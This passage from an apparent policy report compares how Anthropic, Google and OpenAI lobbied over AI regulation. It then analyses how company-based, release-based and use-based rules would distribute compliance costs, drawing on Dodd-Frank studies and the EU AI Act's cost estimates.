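Companies also respond to regulation by trying to change it. In California, their positions depended on what a bill required as well as on what it regulated. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold but mostly required disclosure.

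The three leading developers each published a blueprint for federal legislation in 2026. ARI criticizes these blueprints, as it does existing laws, for not requiring adequate safety practices. This seems a little harsh on Anthropic, whose chief executive supports a power to block dangerous models. ARI could reply that a power to block a release doesn't set a standard for how a company works the rest of the year.

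The companies had already stated their preferences about what to regulate. Google and OpenAI did so in submissions to the White House in March 2025, and Anthropic did so in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that July.

| Company | What it asked for in 2025 | Main regulated unit | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published safety frameworks from developers with roughly $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending | Company | Competitors would have to publish much of what Anthropic already did |
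| Google | Rules for particular applications, enforced by existing regulators, with deployers responsible for their own uses | Product or use | Less responsibility for what customers do with its models |
| OpenAI | A voluntary partnership with the federal government, including model testing, and relief from state laws | Company, through an agreement | One set of officials to deal with instead of many states |

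Anthropic's test requires a company to meet only one of its criteria, so it would cover the hypothetical lab that spends $5 billion a year and has no revenue. That lab might become one of Anthropic's most serious competitors. The proposal is therefore both good policy and good for Anthropic's business, and it is hard to say which motive came first.

A rule about uses would spare Google as a model developer, but it would cover many of Google's own uses, because the company also runs some of the world's largest consumer products. Google's position is therefore less clearly selfish than it looks. Google can afford the lawyers it would need to comply, while a start-up that sells one hiring tool would find the same rule much more expensive.

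OpenAI's proposal would have left the company the most freedom, since it could in principle have ended a voluntary partnership. But a company that relies on a cooperative relationship instead of a statute has little protection when officials ask for more than it expected to give, as happened to OpenAI in June 2026, when the government limited who could use GPT-5.6.

Google and OpenAI both wanted federal law to override state rules, and this may have been worth more to them than whether the rules applied to companies, models, releases or products. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit every year, a developer that needed only one would save $18 million a year. ARI's blueprint proposes a narrower version, in which federal compliance would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. Companies could still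 be sued under state law.

Political spending also indicates how much these questions matter to the industry. In August 2025, investors including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to oppose what they saw as excessive state regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry is evidently divided about how much regulation it wants, so legislators who hear that it can't accept a rule should ask which companies object.

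### What compliance costs, and who pays

Companies usually know more about their compliance costs than anyone else, but they have a reason to exaggerate them. Surveys of banks put the annual cost of the Dodd–Frank rules at 1.8% to 9.9% of profits, while Alvero and colleagues used banks' behaviour to estimate it at about 0.5%. The two methods don't measure exactly the same thing, but the gap is large enough to justify some suspicion of an AI developer's forecast of its own compliance costs.

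Their study also suggests that stricter rules for the largest companies may not restrain them. In their simulation, big banks gained market share after the Dodd–Frank Act even though they had the strictest duties. Medium-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the next threshold, and fewer small banks entered the market because they expected higher costs later. In the French study, by contrast, small firms gained and large ones lost.

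Opponents of company-based rules often argue that the rules entrench incumbents. The bank study gives this argument some support, although the overall effects it found were small. Small firms pay nothing until they cross the threshold, but the prospect of crossing it makes growth less attractive.

How much this matters depends on how sharply a developer's costs rise at the threshold. Suppose the duties for large developers cost $20 million a year. They would take 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $4 billion a year on AI, and 20% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. A law that covered only the larger developer would hardly affect competition, while one that covered both might put the smaller out of business. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want any company-based threshold to be high. A legislature could also phase the duties in, although this would create more thresholds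 to dispute. If a developer had to publish a framework at $500 million in revenue, hire an auditor at $1 billion and admit an outside verifier at $5 billion, no single step would be expensive enough to be worth avoiding.

As computing gets cheaper, more small developers will face the same compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if developers try to stay just below it, regulators may start auditing how they count compute. Developers and regulators would then spend money measuring compute without making any model safer.

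Release rules harm small developers mainly through delay. If approval takes two months, a large technology company can rely on income from its other products, but a start-up with one model and six months of cash would spend a third of that cash before earning anything.

Rules about uses put the cost on many more firms. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system priced at €170,000. Verification might add another €3,000 to €7,500. Each user would also pay about €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight where appropriate. These estimates predate the final law, and the Commission had a reason to keep them low.

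Even on those figures, the customers pay most of the cost. The software firm with 400 customers for its hiring tool would spend at most €14,500 to make the tool comply, while its customers would together spend between €2 million and €3.2 million a year. A cost of €8,000 is trivial for a supermarket chain, but it would give a restaurant that hires six people a year a good reason to go back to reading CVs by hand.

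So rules about uses are probably harder on small firms than rules about large companies, at least when the uses are as common as hiring. The money small firms spend on compliance isn't necessarily wasted, because somebody has to check how a hiring tool treats applicants, and exempting small employers would leave their applicants unprotected. The software firm could do more of the checking once for all its customers, such as by building the monitoring into the tool. A law that placed more of the duty on the software firm would still regulate the product, but 400 employers would not each have to work out how to oversee a model they know almost nothing about.
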